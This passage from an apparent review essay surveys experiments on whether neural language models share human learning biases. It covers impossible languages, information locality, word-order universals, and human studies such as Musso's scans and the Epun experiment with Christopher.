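On BLiMP and two other broad collections of grammar tests, tree-guided attention did best, followed by the fading penalty. On POSH-BENCH, the differences were much smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention helped with questions and binding but not with islands, even though islands involve links between distant words. Brackets combined with the fading penalty helped with islands. No single bias improved performance on all four constructions.

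This experiment is not enough to conclude that children have a separate bias for each construction. It used one network size, one amount of text, and one version of each bias with fixed settings. Training also differed, because the network with tree-guided attention was trained on single sentences, like those in the tests, while the networks with other biases were trained on longer stretches of text.

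### From trained words to new ones

Learning words also requires children to go beyond their examples. After learning that balls are round and blocks are square, they expect a new noun to name things that share a shape. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether transformers learn this more general rule. The training text consisted of invented sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". The shape word for blickets was always "mundi", while the words for colour and texture varied. The other nouns followed the same pattern, each with its own shape word.

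In 120 runs with models of three sizes and eight versions of the text, the models always chose the right shape word for nouns they had been trained on. For new nouns, models trained on the standard version were right 51 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Cacioli concludes that models trained on next-token prediction at this scale learn their examples but not the rule behind them.

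The test may not support that conclusion. As Cacioli describes it, the model gets a new noun and has to choose between two shape words, apparently without an example of what the noun refers to. A child who had learned that nouns go with shapes would have to guess too. A fairer test would describe one object that has the new name, then check whether the model extends the name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour.

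Another version of the text, in which some nouns went with a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, provides better evidence. For these nouns, the models were right 98 to 100 per cent of the time when they saw the noun in its usual sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time when they saw it alone. They may have relied on the sentence pattern, or defaulted to shape words whenever the pattern was missing. Either way, they had not learned which kind of feature went with which noun.

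## Impossible languages: do models find them harder to learn?

Many of the models discussed so far differed from children by learning too little. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models learn too much. They wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell quote the passage and defend it.

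An impossible language is an invented language that linguists believe nobody could acquire as a native language. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) trace the idea to Chomsky. He argued in 1991 that anyone who knows the principles of Universal Grammar, the innate endowment he proposed, can design languages that the human language faculty can't attain. Chemla and Nefdt add that in a weaker version of the idea, people merely have strong biases against such languages.

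The accusation matters because a learner that picks up every pattern equally easily can't help explain why human languages have the patterns they do. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which Chomsky compared such models to a theory of physics that permits everything, including events that never happen.

The essay linked its claim to an experiment on recurrent networks in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020). Mitchell and Bowers trained the networks on unnatural text, for example with partly reversed sentences, and the networks still learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. The weights that handled natural and unnatural sentences overlapped substantially, which Mitchell and Bowers took as a sign that the networks' knowledge was unlike a person's. The experiment shows that recurrent networks can learn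 some impossible patterns, but not that they do so "with equal facility", because two networks can reach the same accuracy on agreement even if learning it was much harder for one of them.

### Making English impossible

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about ease directly. They wrote rules that turn each sentence of an English corpus into one from an impossible language. The table applies some of these rules to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". The rules move tokens, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

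| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each sentence at random | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Shuffle all sentences of the same length in the same way | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Shuffle within windows of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Put every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse everything after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
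| Reverse the whole sentence | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Mark the verb's number four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Mark the verb's number four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

In the last two languages, a separate marker (S for singular, P for plural) replaces the verb's ending. Linguists know of no human language with a rule based on counting words in this way.

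Each family of languages has its own control. The control for the shuffles is ordinary English. Because an unpredictable extra token raises perplexity by itself, the control for the reversals keeps the R in the same random places but reverses nothing. The control for the counting rules puts the marker straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", which is close to how English works.

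### Which versions were harder

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from random weights on each version of the 100-million-word BabyLM text. They used five random seeds per version and trained for 3,000 steps, about 10 to 12 passes through the text. During training, they measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered by the same rule.

The learning curves separated after about 500 steps. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length. Languages shuffled within windows were easier to learn, and smaller windows made them easier still. English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

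Random shuffling would raise perplexity for any learner. Nine different tokens can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so even a learner that knew which tokens were coming could only guess their order. The other rules are more informative because a learner that worked them out could recover the English sentence.

Kallini and colleagues published their perplexities only as curves, but Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, give numbers for GPT-2 on the same kinds of text. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two families of larger models already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. The table shows how far perplexity rose above the control, in per cent.

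| Altered English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84 | 92 | 39 |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58 | 37 | 17 |
| Every second token first | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33 | 13 | 1 |
| Partial reversal | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Marker four tokens after the verb | 8 | 0 | – |
| Full reversal | 1 | 0 | – |

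The GPT-2 column largely agrees with Kallini and colleagues' ranking, except on the rule that counts words. The 33 per cent rise for that rule is hard to reconcile with their nearly identical curves, especially as the rule moves only one token per verb.

Most of the gaps shrank in the larger models. Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable, and that large models therefore support the linguists' claim. But these models had already been trained on English before the researchers trained them on the altered text, and may have learned to translate it back, so we can infer little about a learner whose first language is the impossible one.

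### Can GPT-2 count to four?

Kallini and colleagues also tested the verb markers separately, using surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a token. In one test, they measured the marker's surprisal where it belonged. In the other, they left the marker out and measured how much higher the next token's surprisal was than the marker's would have been. If a model has learned the rule, the marker's surprisal should be low in the first test and the difference should be large in the second.

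On both tests, the model trained on the control did best throughout training. The models trained on the counting languages also learned where the marker goes, but less well. They did better when the rule counted tokens, which have no close human equivalent, than when it counted words.

The researchers then tested where the networks stored the subject's number. They ran a network on the opening of a sentence with a singular subject, and replaced its internal activity at one position and layer with the activity from the same opening with a plural subject. If the network switched to predicting the plural marker, that position must have been carrying the subject's number. In all three languages, the networks stored the number at the subject up to about the third layer, and at the last token before the marker in higher layers. So they learned the same solution for the natural and the unnatural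 rule. With the control language, they had nearly perfected it after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than with the counting rules.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suspect that the bias behind their ranking is related to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. A miniature language illustrates this. It has four equally common sentences, each made up of "salt pepper" or "bread butter" followed by "cup saucer" or "knife fork". Swapping the two middle words, so that "salt pepper cup saucer" becomes "salt cup pepper saucer", separates the words that predict each other.

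The table gives the learner's uncertainty about each word in bits. The uncertainty is one bit when the learner is choosing between two equally likely words, and zero when it can predict the word with certainty.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New order, learner remembers the whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New order, learner remembers one word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

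In the original order, a learner that remembers only one word can predict the next word as well as one that remembers the whole sentence. In the new order, "salt" still predicts "pepper", but a learner that remembers only "cup" can't use "salt" to make the prediction. The language contains as much information as before, but a learner with a one-word memory is twice as uncertain about what comes next.

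Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measurement called m-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who can see only the m − 1 symbols before it:

H(next | C) = Σ over c of Pr(C = c) × H(next | C = c),

where C is that short stretch of preceding symbols. With m = 2, the miniature language has a local entropy of 0.5 bits per word in the original order and 1 bit in the new one.

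The study used only reversible rearrangements that keep each sentence the same length. These don't change the average uncertainty about each word given everything before it. A perfect learner with perfect memory would therefore reach the same perplexity on English and on all its rearranged versions, so any difference must come from the learner.

Someya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on English and on rearranged versions of it, and both did steadily worse as local entropy rose. This is weak evidence alone, because a shuffle that separates related words also tends to follow a more complicated rule. They then found the same trend with languages from randomly generated automata, which are simple machines that move between a few states and emit a symbol at each step. This makes it less likely that the particular shuffles caused the trend.

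Locality accounts for much of Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages by difficulty. Shuffling words within windows of three keeps related words close, while windows of ten can put them far apart. Full reversal barely hurts learning because adjacent words stay adjacent. It also leaves local entropy unchanged, since that depends only on how often each short run of words occurs, and reversal keeps every run in reverse order. The counting rules move a single marker and leave the other words in place.

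It is less obvious why transformers should have this bias, because with attention they have no counterpart to the failing memory in the example. Kallini and colleagues attribute the bias to training on next-token prediction. In people, the usual explanation is that memory is limited and speech arrives one word at a time. If both explanations are right, the bias has different causes in transformers and people.

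### Twelve languages, then nine

All of this was in English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues first repeated the English experiment with a tenth of the text and got the same ranking. They then trained GPT-2-small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences and three seeds for each version.

In 11 of the 12 languages, perplexity was lower for the real language than for any of its shuffled or reversed versions at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave slightly but not significantly lower perplexity. In several languages, including French and Portuguese, some of the differences faded as training went on.

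Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, got more mixed results with a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Partial reversal made the three languages they report harder to learn, but full reversal made Italian easier. Swapping the first and third words of every sentence, a rule that no human language has, made all four languages easier to learn, which locality doesn't predict.

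Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*) ran a larger experiment, training GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower learning curve in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892), and most of the paired curves almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words raised the curve in eight of the nine languages. Reversing the whole sentence and exchanging the first and third words each did so in only two. The other three changes (a shuffle determined by sentence length, partial reversal and a marker three words after each verb) together raised it in 16 of 27 comparisons.

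This is a serious conflict, because a shuffle fixed by sentence length was among the hardest languages in the earlier experiments. A few differences in method might explain it:

- Ziv, Lan and Chemla's tokens were whole words. The earlier experiments used pieces of words, so their shuffles also tore words like "bookshelf" apart.
- Their computing time, about 81 hours at an hour per run, matches a single run of each version and control. When two curves nearly coincide, the random seed can decide which is lower, and the count of 28 gives a hair's breadth the same weight as a large gap.
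- If the models had learned little beyond which words are common, changing the order would hardly affect them. A comparison with a model that ignores word order would settle this.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla themselves mention the tokenizer and the training settings, and reply, reasonably, that a measure of learnability shouldn't be so sensitive to them. Kallini and colleagues tried three warm-up schedules for the learning rate and got the same ranking each time, but nobody has yet varied the tokenizer alone. Results for full reversal look especially unstable. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a loss of 1.81 for GPT-2-small on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. That gap is far bigger than anyone else found, but it comes from one run of each.

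### Comparing Russian with scrambled English

Some of these researchers also applied a stricter test, that every real language should be easier for models than every impossible one, and models failed it. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues found higher perplexity for Russian, Turkish and Arabic than for English shuffled in windows of three. A simple classifier they trained to tell real from impossible languages by perplexity reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ziv, Lan and Chemla found that perplexity differed much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions, so each language clustered with its own impossible versions. They conclude that GPT-2 does not consistently separate possible languages from impossible ones.

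I would put little weight on this comparison, because the languages' tokens differ.

A model can score worse on a language with long, varied word forms even if that language is no harder to learn. Children, for example, acquire Russian as reliably as English. Testing on translated sentences keeps the content the same across languages, but the tokens still differ. Comparisons within one language avoid this problem, so arguments for or against the models should rest on them.

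### What would count against the models?

Bowers and Mitchell, who ran the 2020 experiment, argue that none of this refutes Chomsky. They say Kallini and colleagues found only two languages that were clearly harder than English. One was a random shuffle, with no order to learn. The other was the shuffle fixed by sentence length, which amounts to a separate random language for each length. On any theory, learning many languages is harder than learning one. The remaining languages, including a partial reversal like the one Bowers and Mitchell used, were almost as easy as English.

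Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the 2024 experiment, had cited the experiments as evidence for human-like biases. They answered in April 2026 that *all* the altered versions were harder than English. Both descriptions fit the same curves, in which English was always lowest, but often by only a small margin.

The point about complexity is partly right. The large gap for the shuffles doesn't show a bias specific to language, because it could reflect a general bias against needlessly complicated rules, which nobody doubted that models have. But the point about complexity doesn't support the original claim either. If people can't learn such a shuffle because it is too complicated, the models share that limitation.

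Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They argue that we should therefore expect models to learn some languages badly, whereas every impossible language that models learn well is evidence against the models. But the theorems don't determine *which* data a learner will be bad at. They allow for a transformer that learns scrambled English better than English, so it is informative that transformers usually don't.

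Much of the disagreement comes from testing two different claims. One is that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. A single reliable difference is enough to refute this, and the window shuffles provide one. The other claim is that models have the same limits as people, which is false if they learn even one impossible language as easily as a real one. Full reversal is probably such a language. Futrell and Mahowald accept that current models don't share all human biases, but argue that a model can be informative without sharing them all. They add that people in one experiment learned an impossible rule about as well as a real one.

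Another objection is that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of more and less impossible languages is arbitrary, because no theory explains what makes one language more impossible than another (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model Probabilities Cannot Reliably Distinguish Between Possible and Impossible Language*). Kallini and colleagues concede that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and chose examples they considered beyond dispute.

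Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose that researchers train models on clearly possible and clearly impossible languages, and treat successes and failures alike as data about the models' biases rather than as passes or fails. Researchers would then state how each bias might correspond to something in people, and change the models to sharpen the distinction between the two kinds of language, for instance by limiting the models' memory to strengthen locality. Eventually they might use the models to judge unclear cases.

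The proposal is sensible, but if researchers keep adjusting a model until it separates the languages on their list, the separation is no longer evidence of anything. They would need to hold out some languages for testing.

Even a reliable difference in how easily models learn languages would not fully explain which languages exist. Ziv and colleagues point out that a small learning advantage may not be enough to explain why a kind of language doesn't exist, although small advantages can grow over generations of learners. A language that is easy to learn may also be missing for other reasons, such as being awkward to communicate in.

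### Counting against phrases

Both camps accept that heavy shuffling makes English harder for models to learn, that GPT-2 can learn a rule that counts words, and that models lack some of the limits linguists ascribe to people. Their central disagreement is about whether models prefer rules about phrases to rules about word positions.

None of the experiments so far tests that. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains why the experiment with counting languages doesn't. In those languages a marker stands four places from the verb, but in the control it stands next to the verb, so any learner with a bias towards locality would do better on the control. The comparison doesn't address linguists' observation that human languages have many long-distance rules based on phrases and none based on counting.

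Hunter suggests keeping the counting language and comparing it with one in which the marker comes at the end of the phrase that follows the verb:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

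Building such a corpus is hard because a program has to find the right phrase in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about some cases. Hunter also describes an alternative that needs less parsing. One language keeps the marker next to the verb, and the other puts it four words after where an auxiliary like "will" would stand, as in "He always clean his messy S bookshelf".

Kallini and Potts have welcomed these pairs as test cases. In the examples above, the phrase rule puts the marker closer to the verb on average, so locality alone could favour it. To separate the two readings, researchers would have to choose sentences in which the average distance and the local entropy are the same under both rules, and score the placement of the marker instead of overall perplexity. They would also need several seeds and more than one language, because the earlier results changed so easily.

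If models then learned both rules equally fast, locality would be the main thing they share with people here, and Bowers and Mitchell would be right that models lack the preference for phrases. If models learned the phrase rule faster, they would have the asymmetry that linguists describe. This preference might come from the rest of the training text, which is English and full of phrases, so critics could still argue that children are born with it, but they could no longer claim that a learner needs Universal Grammar to have it.

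## Word-order patterns: do models prefer what is common across languages?

A very rare word order can still be learnable. Children who grow up with Hixkaryana, an Amazonian language, learn to put the object first, then the verb, then the subject (OVS), which hardly any other language does. About 86.5 per cent of languages put the subject first, followed by the verb and object as in English (SVO) or by the object and verb as in Japanese (SOV), according to a 1986 survey cited in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen, 2019).

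Some word orders may be common because they are easier to learn. Children sometimes reanalyse what they hear, and if their reanalyses tend towards easier grammars, those grammars will spread over many generations. An artificial learner with the same biases as children should then find common orders easier to learn than rare ones.

### Head direction and harmony

The head of a phrase is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, such as the verb in "eat apples" or the preposition in "in Tokyo". English is mostly head-initial, meaning that heads come before their dependents. Japanese is head-final, so its speakers say the equivalent of "apples eat" and "Tokyo in". A word like "in" that follows its noun is called a postposition.

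A language is harmonic if its heads are on the same side in different kinds of phrase. In a 1963 survey of 30 languages, Joseph Greenberg noticed that many languages are harmonic, and Matthew Dryer refined the pattern in 1992 using 625 languages. For example, SVO languages usually have prepositions and SOV languages usually have postpositions.

Chomsky and Howard Lasnik attributed harmony to an innate setting for head direction. But a harmonic grammar is probably shorter to describe, because one rule can replace several, so a general preference for simplicity might be enough to explain harmony. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, set out both explanations and argue that language models can help decide between them.

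### Grammars with switches

English and Japanese differ in much more than word order, so comparing models trained on the two reveals little about the effect of word order alone. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, avoided this problem by writing one small grammar with invented words and six word-order switches.

| Switch | 0 (head-final) | 1 (head-initial) | English |
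|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb phrase | cat eats | eats cat | 0 |
| Verb and object | mouse eats | eats mouse | 1 |
| "That" and its clause | cat eats that | that cat eats | 1 |
| Prepositional phrase | table on cat | cat on table | 1 |
| Adjective and noun | small cat | cat small | 0 |
| Relative clause and noun | drinks milk that cat | cat that drinks milk | 1 |

The switches give 2⁶ = 64 languages. White and Cotterell generated one set of sentences and rearranged it for each language, so the languages differ only in word order. Here is one of their sentences under two settings, with English words in place of the invented ones. The markers SUBJ and OBJ follow the subject and the object.

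| Setting | "People who see me said that dogs slept" |
|---|---|
| 000000, like Japanese | me OBJ see who people SUBJ dogs SUBJ slept that said |
| 011101, like English | people who see me OBJ SUBJ said that dogs SUBJ slept |

They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on each language. The LSTMs reached almost the same perplexity on all 64. The transformers' perplexity varied considerably, but the variation didn't match how common the word orders are in real languages. The transformers did about as well with OVS, one of the rarest orders, as with SOV, the most common. They also had no general preference for harmony. For example, they did worse when the verb–object and relative-clause switches had the same setting, although real languages with the verb before the object almost always put relative clauses after the noun.

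### Adding syntax and limiting memory

Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, asked whether models designed to process sentences more like people do would match real languages better. They tested 23 types of model on nearly the same 64 languages. Some of the models predicted the sentence's parse tree along with its words. A top-down model adds each phrase to the tree before any of its parts, while a left-corner model adds it after the first part. Psychologists consider the left-corner order closer to how people process sentences.

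The researchers then calculated the correlation between how common each order is and how well a model predicted text in that order. A positive value means common orders were easier to predict. The last column averages the correlations within groups of languages with the same order of subject, object and verb.

| Model | All 64 languages | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.12 | 0.17 |
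| LSTM | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Transformer with trees, top-down | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Transformer with trees, left-corner | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Simple recurrent network with trees, top-down | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Trees helped the transformer, especially with the left-corner strategy. The evidence on memory is less consistent. A simple recurrent network overwrites its memory at every word, an LSTM can protect parts of it, and a transformer can access every earlier word in the sentence. Ordinary models with less memory matched real languages better within groups, but this generally wasn't true of models that predicted trees as one long sequence. Memory had no significant effect across all the models together.

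Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in frequency unexplained. None of the models reproduced the ranking of the basic orders, in which SOV is most common, followed by SVO, with the verb-first and object-first orders far behind. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people prefer to start with whoever performs an action, and that this preference comes from how they perceive events, which a model trained only on invented words cannot do. The models with trees, like the networks with tree-guided attention, learned from parses that children don't get.

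### From short sentences to long ones

White and Cotterell's grammar always keeps the verb and object together, so it can't produce OSV or VSO, the order used in Irish. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models*, replaced it with a categorial grammar, in which each word's entry specifies what the word combines with and on which side. The English verb "met" needs an object on its right and a subject on its left. The new grammar covers both missing orders and clauses like "whom I met", for a total of 96 languages. Transformers preferred orders with the subject before the verb more clearly than in the earlier experiments.

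Children hear mostly short sentences but learn to understand long ones. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe therefore tested generalisation to longer sentences in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025). They trained models on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words from each language. The table gives the correlations with word-order frequency, and positive values again mean that common orders were easier. With 96 languages, a correlation must exceed about 0.2 to be significant.

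| Model | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Simple recurrent network | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

On long sentences, the simple recurrent network matched real languages best. El-Naggar and colleagues see this as support for the idea that limited memory shaped word order. But much of the match comes from the network's lower perplexity on the three orders with the subject before the verb, which averaged 92 to 95, compared with 109 to 118 for the other three. The network predicted OSV better than VSO, even though VSO is about three times as common.

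The result also depends on the order of the training data. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained the same kinds of model on the shortest sentences first, which is meant to resemble a child's experience. The simple recurrent network's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.20 on the longest sentences and from 0.17 to −0.21 on those of nine or ten words, a large enough change to show that its preference isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

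### Rewriting real text

Artificial grammars leave out most of what is in real text, including meaning. Researchers can instead change only the word order of a real corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with an English newspaper corpus that linguists had parsed by hand. They trained LSTMs to read a sentence with one verb missing and predict whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

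| Order | Object between subject and verb? | Correct for the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | No | 95.4 |
| SOV | Yes | 90.6 |
| VSO | No | 95.1 |
| VOS | Yes | 89.5 |
| OSV | No | 93.6 |
| OVS | No | 95.7 |

The position of the object, not frequency, explains these scores. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues removed every sentence with an object from the SOV training text. The remaining sentences fit both "the subject comes first" and "the subject is the noun phrase just before the verb". On test sentences whose object differed in number from the subject, accuracy fell to 60 per cent, so the networks often took the nearest noun phrase as the subject.

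Adding endings that mark subjects and objects raised accuracy with VOS order from 89.5 to 98.9 per cent. Real SOV languages use such endings more often than SVO languages do, so their learners may rarely face the difficulty that arises without them. The results therefore don't show that SOV languages are hard to learn.

Ravfogel and colleagues moved only subjects, objects and verbs, and left the other phrases in English order. White and Cotterell objected that this could favour SVO, because that order fits the rest of English. Xu and colleagues studied this kind of fit, or harmony. In 100 million words of Wikipedia text in English and in Japanese, they reversed one kind of phrase at a time to make each language less harmonic. For example, "in the house" became "the house in", while verbs still came before their objects. The other changes reversed verbs and objects, auxiliaries and verbs,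 nouns and possessors, and forms of "be" and what follows them. Using both languages helps distinguish a preference for harmony from a general preference for head-initial or head-final order.

They trained GPT-2-small and a model that fills in masked words, with three seeds each, and compared each altered language with the original:

- At the end of training, perplexity was significantly higher in only one of the ten altered languages, the English version with verbs and objects reversed.
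- Over the whole of training, perplexity was higher for all five altered versions of English but for none of the Japanese ones.
- The models were less accurate at choosing the correct order of the altered phrases in all ten.
- On general grammar tests, they scored significantly lower in six of the ten.

These models therefore learned the less harmonic languages more slowly on some measures, but eventually predicted them almost as well as the more harmonic ones. The evidence from across training is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated 12 measurements from each run as independent.

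Xu and colleagues also warn that their findings "may be due partially or entirely to increased noise" in the altered text. The program that moved the phrases relied on an automatic parser. When it reversed English verbs and objects, about 74 per cent of the changes it made were correct, and it missed about 27 per cent of the changes it should have made. Bowers and Mitchell cite the warning as a reason not to count the study against Chomsky, and point out that the models learned some of the implausible languages easily.

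Noise from parsing errors probably doesn't fully explain the slower learning. The changes to English auxiliaries were about 96 per cent correct, yet the models still learned that version more slowly. A better test would reverse all five kinds of phrase at once. This would make English largely head-final, and so harmonic again, but with even more parsing errors. If models learned this version faster than those with a single reversal, noise couldn't explain the difference.

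### The same architecture on real languages

The preferences found in artificial languages may not carry over to real ones. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) compared small GPT-2-style models trained on 192 artificial languages with existing models of 68 real languages. In the artificial languages, the models preferred head-final phrases. Their strongest preference was for relative clauses before the noun, although about four times as many languages put them after it. Among the basic word orders, SOV was easiest for the models with 5 megabytes of text, but with 10 megabytes the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest.

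For the real languages, the researchers measured how many bits a model needed to encode the same content, where fewer is better. With 5 megabytes of training text, the median was 2.13 bits per English character for both SVO and SOV languages. With a gigabyte, it was 1.32 for SVO languages and 1.45 for SOV languages.

Arzt and colleagues conclude that the advantage of SVO comes from the training data, because languages with more and probably cleaner text online tend to be SVO. This is plausible, but how many resources a language has explained only about a fifth of the growing gap. The rest could come from text quality, which they couldn't measure directly, or from other differences between the languages.

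### What frequency measures

Comparing models with the world's languages assumes that an order is common because people find it easy, but languages also inherit their word order. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all have SVO order and prepositions, but they descend from the same language and their speakers have long been in contact, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Kuribayashi and colleagues counted each language once, and acknowledge that counting language families or speakers instead would give different frequencies.

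A word order can also spread because it helps listeners. In SVO, the verb separates the subject from the object, which makes them easier to tell apart. This could make SVO common even if children found it no easier to learn than other orders.

If a model doesn't learn common word orders more easily than rare ones, that is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks human biases. White and Cotterell's transformers did equally well with OVS and SOV, and children might too, if SOV is more common for historical reasons. A model that does favor common orders is also weak evidence of human biases, because it may favor them for reasons unrelated to how humans learn. When dozens of models are tested, some are also likely to match the frequencies better than others by chance.

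Xu and colleagues conclude only that if transformers prefer harmonic languages, such a preference doesn't require a bias specific to language, since transformers also work well on images and proteins. This reasoning is sound, but the effect it depends on may partly be noise. It also wouldn't show that people's preference has the same source. Ziv and colleagues object to using such patterns at all, because they consider weak tendencies across languages unsuitable for arguments about how the language faculty shapes languages.

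Better statistics can remove some of the influence of history. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tested 191 proposed universals while accounting for common descent and geographical proximity, and found support for about a third of them, mostly patterns of word order and hierarchies of grammatical features. The study also found that languages tend to change towards these patterns, which inheritance alone wouldn't explain. These patterns would be a better benchmark for models than raw counts of languages. But Verkerk and colleagues attribute them to cognitive and communicative pressures together, and a model trained only to predict text doesn't have to communicate with anyone.

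## Direct comparisons with human learners

A preference found in a model is only a hypothesis about people until researchers test people too. They have done this mainly by teaching small invented languages to volunteers, mostly adults who already have a first language, or by comparing a model's progress in training with records of what children acquiring their first language say at different ages.

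### Can people learn impossible rules?

Critics of language models often assume that people can't learn impossible languages. Musso, Moro and colleagues tested this assumption with native German speakers in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003). They taught the volunteers real rules of Italian or Japanese and "unreal" rules that used the same words but broke principles the researchers considered universal. During the training, they measured activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe involved in grammar.

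Activity there increased over time only while the volunteers were learning the real rules, in both Italian and Japanese. But they still learned the unreal rules. According to Futrell and Mahowald, they learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one.

Musso and colleagues conclude from the scans that biological constraints help people become competent in a new language. Futrell and Mahowald, on the other side of the debate, use the accuracy scores to question whether people themselves fail on impossible languages. Those scores don't support the claim in *Artificial grammar learning*, an overview by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, that the experiment shows people can learn a new language only if it follows the principles of natural grammar.

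The scans suggest a difference from GPT-2, which stored a subject's number in the same places whether the rule was natural or based on counting. But they don't show that the difference is innate. The volunteers had spoken German since childhood, and real rules of Italian are probably more like German than the unreal ones are, so Broca's area might be responding to a familiar kind of rule. The accuracy scores are just as hard to apply to children, because an adult can work out an unreal rule by reasoning.

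### Christopher and the invented language Epun

*Learning the impossible* (Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla, 1993) tried to separate grammar from puzzle-solving by teaching Christopher, a 31-year-old who was good at languages and bad at puzzles. He lived in care because he couldn't look after himself, but he could translate from about sixteen languages into English. He scored between 40 and 75 on non-verbal intelligence tests, where the average is 100, but his verbal scores were normal or better.

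Over about nine months, the researchers taught Christopher a language they had invented, called Epun, almost entirely in writing. They started with ordinary grammar and later added rules they thought no human language could have. Four first-year linguistics students learned Epun for comparison. The researchers expected Christopher to fail on the impossible rules and the students to work them out by general reasoning.

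| Epun rule | Christopher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Negate a sentence by putting the verb before the subject, with no word for "not" | 3 of 8 right at first, then 4 of 8 | No errors |
| Put the object first in the past tense | 0 of 13 right over two exercises | Only one made many errors |
| Emphasise a sentence by adding "-nog" to its third word | Didn't learn it | Didn't learn it |
| After "she and I", use the verb ending for a female "they" | Learned it, and extended it to "he and I" | One learned it, the others used the ending for "we" |

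The emphasis rule most resembles the counting rules that researchers have tried on GPT-2. With English words, it gives "The man went-nog yesterday" but "Lodon went yesterday-nog", where Lodon is a name. The students tried many hypotheses about which kind of word or phrase "-nog" belonged to, but none worked. Smith and Tsimpli later described the failure as an added twist, because they had expected the students to cope.

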